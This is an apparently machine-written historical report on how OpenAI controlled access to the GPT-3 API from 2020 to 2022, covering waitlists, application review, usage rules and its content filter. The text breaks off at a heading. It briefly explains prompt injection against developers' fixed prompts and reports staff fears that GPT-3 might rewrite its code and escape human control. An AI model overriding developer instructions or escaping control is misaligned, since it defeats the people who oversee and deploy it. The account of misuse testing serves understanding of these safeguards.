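# Access Controls and Application Review for OpenAI's GPT-3 API, 2020–2022, as an Early Form of Misuse Testing

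## GPT-3 and OpenAI's decision to sell access instead of releasing the model

GPT-3 is a large language model, a computer program that continues whatever text it receives. The artificial intelligence company OpenAI described it in a research paper in May 2020 and began to sell access to it on 11 June 2020. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers through an application programming interface (API) and received text back, but they did not receive the model itself. Developers built applications on the API, and the users of those applications might have no dealings with OpenAI.

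OpenAI could set conditions on the use of GPT-3 because every request passed through its servers. Until November 2021 it ran a private beta, open only to people it had admitted from a waitlist. It reviewed customers' applications before they went live, filtered and limited output, watched for misuse and could end a customer's access. AI companies now also look for misuse through red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can fix the faults. That practice was still new in the AI industry when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, and the company learned much of what it knew about misuse by watching customers.

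### How a prompt steered GPT-3

A language model like GPT-3 estimates which piece of text is likely to come next, adds a piece, and repeats. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3. OpenAI trained it on a very large body of text, much of it from the web. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

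Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a particular task usually meant retraining it on thousands of examples. With GPT-3, a user could instead describe or demonstrate the task in the prompt, which is the text the user gives the model. In one demonstration, the prompt contained a clumsy sentence labelled as poor English, a corrected version labelled as good English, and a second clumsy sentence. GPT-3 then corrected the second sentence without any change to the model itself. A prompt could contain only an instruction, one worked example, or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

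GPT-3's results were uneven. It scored 65.2% on 374 analogy questions from an American college entrance exam when the prompt included examples, while college applicants averaged 57%. But it did little better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues also noticed that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese melts in a fridge.

GPT-3's flexibility also made misuse hard to separate from ordinary use. A prompt containing three phishing emails works the same way as one containing three customer-service emails, and it takes no more skill to write. Brown and colleagues had not fine-tuned the model (trained it further for particular behaviour), so it had not been trained to refuse requests. OpenAI therefore had to enforce any rules about acceptable use outside the model, by deciding who could use it, what they could build and which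 outputs to allow.

Controlled deployment means releasing a model to a limited set of users under conditions that the developer can tighten, loosen or withdraw. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) lists measures such as starting with a small user base, piloting new uses, reviewing use cases, and capping how much text a customer can request. Unlike red teamers, who attack a system on purpose and record what worked, customers use it for their own purposes. Those who abuse it have good reason to hide what they are doing, so the developer has to detect the misuse.

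### GPT-2 and the trouble with released weights

OpenAI had earlier tried to limit misuse of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, by releasing it in stages. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model for fear of malicious use and published only a small version with 124 million parameters. It released a 355-million-parameter version in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, explains that staged release was meant to leave time between versions to weigh risks and benefits.

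OpenAI used some of that time to have outsiders study misuse. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though some of the samples were hand-picked. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that it could then produce propaganda. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but said it could not be aware of every threat.

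Critics had called OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 overblown, and some called it a publicity stunt. The caution also had a practical limit, since other groups could build the same model. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one independent researcher announced on Twitter that he had replicated it and intended to publish the result.

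A staged release lets a developer control when a model comes out, but very little after that. Anyone who has the file of the model's weights, or parameters, can copy it, run it on their own machines and fine-tune it as the Middlebury researchers did, and the developer sees none of this. Deleting the original file does not remove the copies. Developers can't always control the timing either. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that Stability AI tried a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

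OpenAI and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, disagree about what the GPT-2 episode meant. In 2025 the company described it as a case of outsized caution, based on the assumption that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes Brundage as replying that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, in line with its later practice of deploying and learning. On his account, the API continued the GPT-2 approach, except that OpenAI could now also restrict or withdraw access after granting it.

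### What OpenAI checked before the API opened

The paper by Brown and colleagues is the fullest public record of OpenAI's checks on GPT-3 before launch. It includes a section on deliberate misuse, bias tests, and an experiment on whether people could recognise machine-written news.

Brown and colleagues took the method for their misuse section from computer security, where analysts identify threats and then judge how likely and how damaging each would be. The possible misuses they listed were misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays and invented cover stories for scams. Many of these are limited by how much passable text people can write, and a machine that writes it removes that limit.

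Brown and colleagues then considered who might misuse GPT-3. To track attackers of low or middling skill, OpenAI had been monitoring forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. It saw a good deal of talk about misuse after GPT-2 appeared in spring 2019, but the talk tracked media coverage, and since then it had found fewer experiments and no successful deployments. State-sponsored and other well-funded groups do not discuss their operations in the open, so OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in the relevant operations since GPT-2. Brown and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled actors was not immediate, though much more reliable models could change that. In their example, a disinformation bot that writes coherently 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which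 limits how far the operation can grow.

The weakness of this analysis is that it forecasts misuse of GPT-3 from what people had done with GPT-2, a far less capable model that took more technical skill to run. OpenAI could hardly have avoided this, since the forum users it was watching had no access to GPT-3.

The news experiment tested GPT-3 itself. Brown and colleagues took 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com and had models of several sizes write an article of about 200 words for each. The prompt contained three earlier news articles to set the style. For each model, around 80 participants in the United States read a mixture of real and generated articles and rated each on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. A program selected the outputs so that nobody could pick the best ones. Another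 group judged articles from a deliberately bad model, as a check on participants' attention.

| Source of the generated articles | Length | Mean accuracy of readers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | about 200 words | 86% | 83–90% |
| Smallest GPT-3 version (125 million parameters) | about 200 words | 76% | 72–80% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | about 200 words | 52% | 49–54% |
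| Deliberately bad model | about 500 words | 88% | 84–91% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | about 500 words | 52% | 48–57% |

Accuracy here is the share of answers that were correct, excluding "I don't know" responses, so guessing would give 50%. Readers of GPT-3's articles did about as well as if they had guessed. They did no better on the longer articles, which continued 12 world news stories from Reuters, although earlier research had suggested that people get better at spotting machine text as they see more of it. Accuracy was lowest, at 12%, for an article about a split in the United Methodist Church.

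Brown and colleagues called this a concerning milestone. It was a real finding about what the model could do, but it fell some way short of a test of misuse, because the headlines came from a real news site and nobody was trying to deceive anyone about a chosen subject, persuade readers of something false, or run a campaign at scale.

The bias tests gave GPT-3 the start of a sentence and measured how likely certain words were to come next. After openings such as "The detective was a", the model gave a male word a higher probability than a female one for 83% of 388 occupations. Brown and colleagues also averaged the logarithm of the ratio of female to male probability across occupations. A score of zero means balance, and a negative score means male words were more likely. The score was −1.11 for the plain sentence, −1.15 when "incompetent" preceded the occupation, and −2.14 when "competent"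 did. If these are natural logarithms, male words were about three times as likely as female ones in the plain sentence and more than eight times as likely with "competent" added.

For each prompt about race or religion, Brown and colleagues generated 800 samples and counted which words appeared. Words near "Black" had the lowest sentiment score in five of the seven model sizes they compared. "Violent", "terrorism" and "terrorist" appeared more often with Islam than with other religions. They described the analysis as preliminary and warned that prompts that mention race will produce text that dwells on it.

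A web search found no record of organised red teaming of GPT-3 before June 2020. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's external red teaming from the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and a footnote mentions "preliminary risk assessments" for the launches of GPT-3 and the code-writing model Codex. The credits of the GPT-3 paper do use the word "red-teamed", but for Gretchen Krueger's work on the paper's policy sections. Staff may still have probed the model privately without leaving a public record.

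Red teaming was already being discussed in AI before OpenAI launched the GPT-3 API. In April 2020, two months before the launch, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defined a red team exercise as a structured search for flaws in a plan, organisation or technical system, often by a dedicated team that adopts an attacker's mindset and methods. It recommended that organisations developing AI run such exercises on their own systems, but noted that few had the expertise. Its lead author, Brundage, worked at OpenAI at the time.

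Some outsiders used GPT-3 before the public announcement. VentureBeat reported on launch day that the search company Algolia, the chatbot maker Replika, Reddit and the Middlebury Institute were among those that had piloted the API. Middlebury's participation is the closest thing to outside misuse testing before the launch, but the announcement did not describe what Middlebury's researchers had tried.

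### The launch and the reasons for an API

The API was OpenAI's first commercial product. In its announcement of 11 June 2020, the company said it was starting with a private beta because it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model.

The first reason for selling access was that the revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. OpenAI had set up a for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion at around the same time. In *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020), chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI could not succeed in its mission without doing things like this along the way.

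The second reason was the size of the models, which made them expensive to run and difficult for anyone but a large company to deploy. VentureBeat cited estimates that GPT-3 needed more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run and cost more than $12 million to train. An API would put the technology within reach of small businesses, but it could also put it within reach of petty spammers, most of whom could not have afforded to run published weights. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, told Vanian that users of the new product needed no machine learning expertise, which meant that spammers would not need it either.

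The third reason was control. OpenAI found it hard to predict what people would do with its models, so starting with an API and broadening access over time seemed "inherently safer" than publishing a model, since nobody could adjust access to it afterward. This argument for an API over open release is sound, and the GPT-2 experience supports it. But the announcement did not compare opening an API in June 2020 with waiting until the company had tested the model more thoroughly or built better oversight.

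OpenAI's stated policy on misuse became much more specific three months into the beta, though OpenAI may have been applying parts of it earlier. On 11 June it promised to end access for "obviously harmful use-cases, such as harassment, spam, radicalization, or astroturfing" (faking grassroots support). A copy of the announcement from 31 July, *OpenAI API* (2020), has a short answer to readers who asked how to reconcile the new policy with the worries about GPT-2. It bars uses that cause physical or mental harm and adds that OpenAI had "individually vetted" the users so far. The longer answer familiar from later accounts dates from a revision of 18 September. That revision was the first to draw the contrast with GPT-2 directly, saying that malicious use is difficult to prevent once a model is open and that an API let OpenAI limit both customers and uses. It also described a mandatory review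 of each application before it went live, and said that applications that let people generate large amounts of text from their own prompts were especially prone to misuse.

### Objections inside the company

Some of OpenAI's staff thought the launch was premature, though the public accounts of their objections are second-hand and differ in places. SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book of that name, reports that the safety team considered the API particularly dangerous because GPT-3 was good at writing code. They feared that a program able to write effective code might rewrite its own and escape human control. According to the guide, the team kept pressing for tighter controls after the launch, but management largely overruled them. It also reports that Dario Amodei, who had led the GPT-3 research, left to found the rival company Anthropic.

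Steven Adler joined OpenAI in December 2020 to manage product safety. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that, as he understood it, the people who left for Anthropic thought OpenAI had started selling AI before it had the technical infrastructure to govern how people used the model. They did not object to selling AI as such. Adler cautions that most of the argument took place before he arrived. Amodei gave a broader explanation when Fortune (2023) asked why he had left. He described a group within OpenAI who believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that scale alone would not give them the right values.

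Adler's version is easier to check against other evidence because gaps in preparation leave traces, whereas the fear that GPT-3 would rewrite itself concerned a capability nobody had demonstrated in it. OpenAI acknowledged one such gap in March 2022. It said it had first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research artifact, so it filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have for a product.

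## How developers were admitted and how their applications were reviewed

During the private beta, OpenAI first decided which developers could experiment with GPT-3 and later decided whether the applications they built could go live. The second review was far more detailed than the first.

### Joining the waitlist

Developers applied for access through a form. *How we got access to GPT-3 in 5 days* (2020), by Flowrite, a start-up then building an email-writing tool, quotes the form's main question. Applicants had to describe briefly how they might use the API and could add early thoughts about benefits or risks. Those without a plan could describe their current product instead.

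By late August 2020 tens of thousands of people had applied. OpenAI admitted applicants in batches, according to *Accessing the OpenAI API*, part of an online course from Educative. Applicants could only guess how OpenAI chose, and Flowrite's team assumed that it favoured ideas that might earn it money, benefit society or help improve the API.

Waiting times varied widely. Flowrite's team submitted an application of about 200 words, decided that the form alone would take too long, and emailed several people at OpenAI, including Greg Brockman. They also took a photograph of themselves with an affectionate message on a flipchart. They got access five days after applying and launched their product five weeks later. Garg, in *How to get access to OpenAI GPT-3 API?*, describes applying without success in July 2020, then applying again in January and getting access the next day. In *Open AI GPT-3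 Access*, a thread on a forum for users of the app-building tool Bubble, one developer reported waiting a little less than a month, while another who had applied in July was still waiting.

Garg understood that someone at OpenAI read each form. He advised applicants to use an email address at their own domain, fill in every field and describe an interesting idea for an application, which they did not have to build. If this was common practice, the form gave OpenAI only weak evidence of what people would do with GPT-3.

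These accounts come from a handful of people, but they suggest that, although OpenAI vetted applicants individually, persistence and a direct email could matter as much as what an applicant said about risk. The waitlist did keep the number of users small enough for OpenAI to monitor. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop whose participants left open who should get access and why, and how a large community could get enough access to search for possible misuse.

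### Experimenting before review

OpenAI gave new users access to the Playground, a web page where they could type prompts and read GPT-3's replies. They could also call the API from their own code. They did not need approval for a particular application until it went live.

The threshold for going live was low. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, a guide for developers, explains that an application was live once it served the API's output to more than five people. Colleagues counted, so a private trial with six users needed approval. Tingiris warns that OpenAI could revoke the API key of anyone who launched without it, immediately and without notice, and could block the account permanently. (The key is the code that identifies a customer's account.)

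This definition covered small trials but not people who used GPT-3 only for themselves. Someone who wanted phishing emails could write them in the Playground and send them from elsewhere, without building an application with six users. Application review dealt mainly with what developers let other people do, and OpenAI had to rely on its terms of service and monitoring to deal with misuse by the account holder.

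### What the guidelines allowed

Developers were supposed to read OpenAI's use-case guidelines before they built anything. *Your favorite A.I. language tool is toxic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that, according to OpenAI, users had to agree to guidelines on safe content and sign terms of service stricter than usual. The guidelines' definition of safety, as quoted by Tingiris, covers physical, psychological and social harm, including injury, death, distress and misinformation.

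The guidelines sorted uses into three classes. OpenAI almost always approved the safest ones. *Structured access* (2022), a paper on controlling AI systems through interfaces like OpenAI's, gives the example of extracting keywords from a passage. OpenAI decided case by case on uses whose risk depended on how sensitive the subject was, such as writing social media posts. It disallowed some uses outright, such as spam. In *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, OpenAI told Harish that it also disallowed misleading users into thinking that a person had written GPT-3's responses. Developers did not have to name GPT-3 or OpenAI, but users had to know that the text was machine-made.

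OpenAI reviewed every application individually and did not automatically approve even those in the safest class.

OpenAI gave uses in some fields extra scrutiny. In a 2022 white paper on the European Union's planned AI Act, OpenAI listed law, medicine, politics, finance and civil services as examples of fields with "high stakes applications", where developers had to clearly identify and manage the risks. The white paper gave two examples from hiring. OpenAI might support a tool that suggested wording for a job posting, because the task was simpler and less risky and the user would review the text before publishing it. It would not support using GPT-3 to determine whether someone was eligible for a job.

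A recruiter could review GPT-3's output in both cases, so the difference is in how much work the checking takes. A recruiter can find a bad sentence in a job posting by reading it, but to find a qualified person whom GPT-3 has wrongly rejected, the recruiter has to assess the candidate again, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. A wrong rejection also does more harm than a bad sentence, and the candidate may never learn of it.

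OpenAI had a reason to present its oversight as strong, because it was citing its restrictions to argue that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. One clause in the draft law would have exempted providers that excluded high-risk uses, but another would have removed the exemption if a provider had sufficient reason to think its system might be misused. OpenAI objected that the second clause would give companies an incentive not to look for misuse. That criticism is fair, even though OpenAI had an interest in the outcome.

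### Why open-endedness mattered most

An open-ended application, which lets users generate large amounts of text from their own prompts, gives much of the API's capability to people who never joined the waitlist and have no OpenAI account. A reviewer can check most of what a keyword extractor does in a few minutes, but cannot list everything people might do with an open-ended application. A GPT-3 tweet generator that caused controversy in July 2020 was an early example of this problem.

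Developers could limit what an application did by putting the user's words inside a fixed prompt. A customer-service tool, for example, might add an instruction to each question to discuss only the company's deliveries. *Structured access* describes such templates as a way to keep applications within bounds. But GPT-3 had no separate channel for the developer's instructions, so a user could try to override them by typing new ones.

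OpenAI therefore suggested further constraints, such as keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person reads the output before anyone relies on it. This catches mistakes and slows down anyone trying to produce text in bulk. It is much less useful when the reviewer is also the person misusing the tool, since a fraudster will approve a convincing scam email.

Restricting who can use an application makes abuse easier to trace. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, its current guide for developers, recommends that users register and log in, and says that requiring a credit card or identity card lowers the risk of abuse further. Such a requirement makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name.

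According to the same guide, limiting the length of user input helps prevent prompt injection, in which a user slips instructions to the model into ordinary input. Limiting the length of output makes the application less useful for writing fake articles or long stretches of propaganda. A script could still join many short outputs together, so developers also needed rate limits, which cap how often a user can make requests.

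Topic limits let both the developer and OpenAI test whether an application keeps to its purpose. If a bot is supposed to discuss only deliveries, any conversation about medicine is clearly a fault. Output filters and other processing can stop some harmful text before a user sees it, including text that GPT-3 produced by accident. Monitoring helps detect patterns that a single output does not reveal, such as 500 friendly product reviews from the same account, each of which looks harmless on its own.

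By March 2021 OpenAI required developers to put some of these measures in place before launch. OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) lists rate limits, user verification and testing, and human-in-the-loop requirements. It also says that OpenAI "red teamed" applications for possible vulnerabilities, but does not describe how. This testing covered customers' products and took place after OpenAI had put the model on sale.

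### The review form

When an application was ready, the developer filled in what OpenAI called a Pre-Launch Review Request. OpenAI had published five of the questions that guided its decisions in September 2020:

1. Is this a currently supported use case?
2. How open-ended is the application?
3. How risky is the application?
4. How do you plan to address potential misuse?
5. Who are the end users of your application?

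According to Tingiris, the form itself collected much more information: contact details, a link to the developer's LinkedIn profile, a video demonstration, and answers about the use case and plans for growth. Tingiris also says that review helped OpenAI and developers plan for the computing resources an application would need, which would explain the questions about growth.

OpenAI required applicants to confirm on its form that they had read the use-case guidelines. They also had to state which features of the API they used, how much text a user could enter, excluding any hidden text that the application added, and how much GPT-3 could return. OpenAI also asked them to describe their customers, the terms of any free trial, and their precautions. The suggested precautions included filters, monitoring, rate limits, the handling of personal information, and telling users that an AI had generated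 the content.

The video could last up to two minutes for each feature. It had to show the application responding to several inputs, at least one of them irrelevant or inappropriate. This requirement was a small misuse test that let reviewers see how the application behaved, which a written promise could not show. But the developer chose the bad input and recorded the result, so a developer who wanted to launch had an incentive to pick one that the application handled well.

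Reviewers also had limited evidence of who was applying. The form accepted "N/A" from people without a LinkedIn profile and "Personal Usage" from those without a company. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a similar review of intended uses for models with dangerous capabilities, but suggests checking identity with documents such as government-issued ID.

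### Two chatbots compared

GPT Answers, an application developed in Tingiris's book, answers questions from a file supplied by the developer. A companion chatbot, by contrast, chats with its user about anything. The guideline text on companion bots is preserved in *Safety guidance*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum. The table shows how the two applications would probably have fared under OpenAI's five questions.

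| OpenAI's question | Bot answering from a fixed file | Open-ended companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Is the use supported? | Yes, in the class that OpenAI almost always approved | No if flirtatious, romantic or sexual; a "very high bar" for general friendship bots |
| How open-ended is it? | Users can ask anything, but the answers come from the file | Users choose the topics and can keep talking indefinitely |
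| How risky is it? | It may give a wrong answer, which matters more for some subjects than others | It may distress users, encourage attachment or drift into medical and legal advice |
| How will the developer address misuse? | Keep answers short and turn away questions that the file does not cover | Filter output, monitor conversations and restrict topics |
| Who are the end users? | People looking for particular information, such as customers | Potentially anyone, including children and people in distress |

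Tingiris concluded that GPT Answers was the kind of application OpenAI almost always approved, because it had a very limited scope and did not generate open-ended responses. Before submitting it, he still looked for ways to make it safer.

By March 2021 OpenAI offered a tool called the Answers endpoint for building bots that answer from a fixed file. It searched the developer's documents for relevant passages and added them to the prompt, and GPT-3 then wrote the reply. GPT-3 could still misread a passage or add something that was not there, but a reviewer could check the answers against the file. A bot with a file about drug doses would have received the stricter treatment given to medical uses.

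The most effective precaution for a companion bot was to limit it to a few subjects, but this spoiled the product, because people want a companion that can talk about whatever is on their minds. OpenAI said in its guidelines that it occasionally approved social chatbots that were not meant as companions, if they had extremely strong controls on topics and types of response. A short answer on its forum, *Is it allowed if I use the API for an open-ended Conversational AI*, said no, citing the risks that people would become attached to the bot or misuse it, and that conversations would stray into high-stakes subjects.

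### Decisions, waiting times and requests for more capacity

OpenAI promised on its form to reply, typically within two business days. It could approve the application, ask for more information or refuse. In jkane's forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, an OpenAI staff member confirmed that safety was the main purpose of review. She said that a high-level summary of an application's design was enough, and that the company tried to explain refusals so that developers could change their products to meet its policies.

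Developers in the same discussion wanted OpenAI to publish examples of successful requests. One was unsure whether a borderline use would probably pass after a quick check or almost certainly fail. The same developer pointed out a possible loophole in OpenAI's limits on summarising user-supplied text. A user could upload a document and ask questions about it, which would produce much the same summary. Whether that broke the rules depended on whether an uploaded document counted as user input.

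Developers also had no formal way to get a ruling on an app before building it. In *How to get a review of an app idea before it's built?*, a developer worried that OpenAI would refuse a storytelling app over its fantasy violence. The developer eventually found that OpenAI's support staff would give advice by email.

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many applications it reviewed, how many it refused or how long decisions took on average. The closest figures are from March 2021, when it reported more than 300 live applications and tens of thousands of developers. A refusal rate cannot be calculated from these figures because many developers may never have applied to launch anything. Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, said in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) that the rate of misuse the company had identified was "really, really low". Without figures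 on refusals, outsiders could not tell whether review had prevented misuse, few people had attempted it, or OpenAI had failed to detect it.

The evidence on review speed is also anecdotal. In *Haven't received an email regarding the result from the OpenAI app request form*, a developer had waited longer than the promised two days, and OpenAI replied that it always answered, whatever the result. OpenAI now reviews apps for its chatbot ChatGPT, and in *I submitted an app, how long should the review process take?* one developer reports waiting almost three months for a refusal.

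An approved application could still reach a spending limit. Developers who needed more had to ask OpenAI for an increase, which gave the company another chance to review a growing product. In *URGENT*, Fahad asked to raise a monthly limit from $120 to $1,000, and OpenAI's staff said that such requests usually took less than one business day. But in *How long does a quota increase take?*, a company that spent more than $10,000 a month waited four or five days, and another developer reported waiting a month. A delay could be serious for a live product, and one developer in Fahad's discussion said that their service had been down for six hours.

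The limit was fairly high for a barrier to misuse. At the prices on the review form, a developer could buy 2 million tokens (the pieces of text that GPT-3 processes) from the largest model for $120. That is roughly 1.5 million words, counting both prompts and output, which is enough for many phishing emails. Fahad also got the increase for what he described as a personal project, without having had an application reviewed.

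### Changing products and changing rules

In application review, OpenAI judged a developer's plan and a short demonstration. After approval, the developer could rewrite the prompt, loosen the limits or find a different audience. *Structured access* notes that OpenAI could in theory tell from the prompts when a chatbot became more open-ended than its developer had promised, but this required monitoring after launch, which review could not replace. OpenAI later cut off one chatbot service, Project December, in a dispute over such controls.

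OpenAI also revised its rules five times between August 2021 and June 2022, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies*, and in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval. Revisions let OpenAI respond to what it was learning, but they could also rule out a product that a developer had already spent months building. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another forum discussion, one developer said this had happened to their team halfway through development.

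That developer accepted that OpenAI had to guard against spam and deception, but found the limits on what chatbots could discuss arbitrary. OpenAI replied that a chatbot could give false information in a medical emergency, encourage prejudice, distress someone or push them towards self-harm, or incite violence. A system connected to physical machinery could cause injury or damage. To reduce these risks, OpenAI said, it allowed only chatbots with a clear business purpose or value to the user.

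The developer replied that context mattered, because a game character would not mislead anyone about a medical emergency and violent talk might be part of the story. He also said that nothing on OpenAI's list explained the ban on flirtatious and sexual chatbots, and he suspected the company was worried about bad publicity.

The point about games is a good one for false information but weaker for distress, because the player is a real person. Another developer in the discussion gave some support to OpenAI's caution. Their team had built a general-knowledge chatbot without a content filter for private testing. It gave good answers about where to go in Hawaii, but when the team asked whether certain racist words were racist, it repeatedly said no.

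When OpenAI banned adult content across the API in November 2021, it gave a more direct reason for restricting sexual material. OpenAI (2021) explained that its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and that it hoped to allow some of them as its filters improved. OpenAI may also have been concerned about publicity, but the difficulty of telling uses apart explains why the ban could cover harmless products too.

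Developers also had trouble finding out the rules for chatbots. In *Safety guidance*, the maker of the chatbot Raven asked about conversations with children, which he could not find mentioned in the guidelines. An OpenAI employee recommended filters and age-appropriate content, and added that open-ended chatbots were currently "a disallowed use case". Another developer asked whether that meant a complete ban or just a very high bar. Raven's maker quoted the guidelines, which set a very high bar for general friendship bots, and decided to keep working on ways to control conversation topics. He expected Raven to remain a research project for the foreseeable future, partly because it made at least a dozen API requests per message.

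## Content rules, filters and limits on output

Application review let OpenAI judge a product before launch, but OpenAI could not tell from it what GPT-3 would write in response to users. One of the first public GPT-3 applications soon showed that OpenAI also needed controls on the text itself.

### The tweet generator

Thoughts, a website run by the developer Sushant Kumar, used GPT-3 to write a tweet from a single word. On 18 July 2020 Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI at Facebook, tried it with "Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust", and posted the results on Twitter. VentureBeat's *The promise and shortcomings of OpenAI's GPT-3* describes many negative statements about Black people, Jewish people and women. AI Incident Database's *Thoughts App Allegedly Created Toxic Tweets* classes the harm as unintentional, since GPT-3 produced the bigotry from prompts that named only a topic.

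Pesenti called GPT-3 creative but unsafe. He wrote that the field needed more progress on responsible AI before anyone put text generators into production. Filtering their output would not resolve this objection, because he opposed allowing such services at that stage.

OpenAI responded by applying toxicity filters to GPT-3, a spokesperson told VentureBeat, adding that testing during the beta might reveal problems. The spokesperson would not explain what the filters did, but promised details in the following weeks. That weekend, Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that the hype about GPT-3 was "way too much" and that the model had serious weaknesses and sometimes made very silly mistakes.

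OpenAI knew of this fault before the beta, since its own researchers had published evidence of racial and religious bias in May. Thoughts added a public page where anyone could produce examples in seconds. Other early users were already filtering output by hand. In tweets collected by AIhub, a website about AI research, the writer Janelle Shane said that she removed problematic output as best she could before posting, and that any game or app built on a language model had to allow for the problem. She warned developers not to build an app that shows people what GPT-3 generates about their names.

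### How the content filter worked

The content filter was a separate language model on OpenAI's servers. A developer first obtained a completion, the text that GPT-3 returned, and then sent it to the filter in a second request. *OpenAI JS content filter*, code that a developer called aliyeysides posted in April 2022, shows how the second request worked. The code places the text after a marker that opens a document, adds the word "Label:" at the end, and asks the filter for exactly one more token. Like GPT-3, the filter predicts the next token, which should be 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. The code treats any other output as unsafe.

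The filter checked only the text the developer sent, with no information about who had asked for it or where it would go. The text did not have to come from GPT-3. Packt's *Testing the content filtering process*, an extract from Tingiris's guide, tries the filter on the question "Are you religious?", and *ProdRev* (Gupta and Das, 2025) describes using the filter to clean product reviews before training a version of GPT-3 on them.

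When the filter returned a label of 2 ("unsafe"), the developer kept it only if the filter had given that label a probability of at least about 70%. Otherwise the developer switched to whichever of 0 and 1 was more probable. The filter returned the natural logarithm of each label's probability, so OpenAI's threshold for label 2 was written as −0.355 (*e*^−0.355 ≈ 0.70).

Suppose the filter gave a completion a 60% chance of being unsafe, 30% of being sensitive and 10% of being safe. The logarithm of 0.6 is about −0.51, which is below the threshold, so the completion would count as sensitive. At 80%, the logarithm would be about −0.22, which is above the threshold, so the completion would count as unsafe.

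OpenAI's documentation recommended that developers not show unsafe completions to end users. In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, an OpenAI representative told Cosmin that developers could show text labelled 0 or 1, and could have GPT-3 generate another completion if the label was 2.

Negative logarithms confused even the people giving advice. Osho, in *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names output as unsafe*, asked about a list of animals that the filter had labelled 2 with a log probability of −0.35437, just above the threshold. The OpenAI representative replied that the list was "good to go" because only values below −0.355 were a problem. Another participant pointed out that this was backwards. A developer who followed the first answer would have blocked the completions the filter was unsure about and shown users the ones it was most confident were unsafe.

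The filter flagged many harmless texts besides the list of animals. When the system flagged an innocent completion in Romanian, Cosmin suspected the word "cum", which means "how" in that language. *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) cites a positive statement that drew a warning of unsafe content and contained the word "lesbian". In *How does the content filter work?*, OpenAI's representative told Giada that the filter erred on the side of caution. Users could report mistakes, but *A Survey on GPT-3* notes that correcting a system through feedback takes time and does not protect the first person who sees a harmful output.

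The filter also worked only if developers called it separately from their applications. OpenAI exempted at least one product, the text adventure game AI Dungeon, from its filters.

### False alarms when harmful text is rare

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if very little of the text it checks is harmful. In a hypothetical example, GPT-3 produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 950 harmful outputs and 49,950 harmless ones.

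| Illustrative outputs | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 flags are correct, or about 1.9%. Even so, harmful text makes up about 1 in 19,000 of the outputs the filter lets through, down from 1 in 1,000 before filtering.

Some kinds of harmful text were rarer than this on OpenAI's service. In the OpenAI paper *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found self-harm in 0.04% of a sample of users' prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. If a filter for hateful threats had the same error rates as the one in the example, only about 0.3% of its flags would be correct.

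How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a text is flagged. If the application requests another completion from GPT-3, a false alarm adds a second request and a short delay. If a person has to review every flagged text, they read more than 50 harmless ones for each harmful one. False alarms are also not spread evenly. Someone writing about lesbians may trigger the filter again on the second and third attempts, because the subject itself sets it off, and may conclude that the product does not work for people like them.

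A developer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the filter would then miss more harmful text. If the filter in the example wrongly flagged only 0.5% of harmless outputs but caught only 80% of harmful ones, about 14% of its flags would be correct, and it would miss 200 harmful outputs instead of 50.

### The nine banned categories

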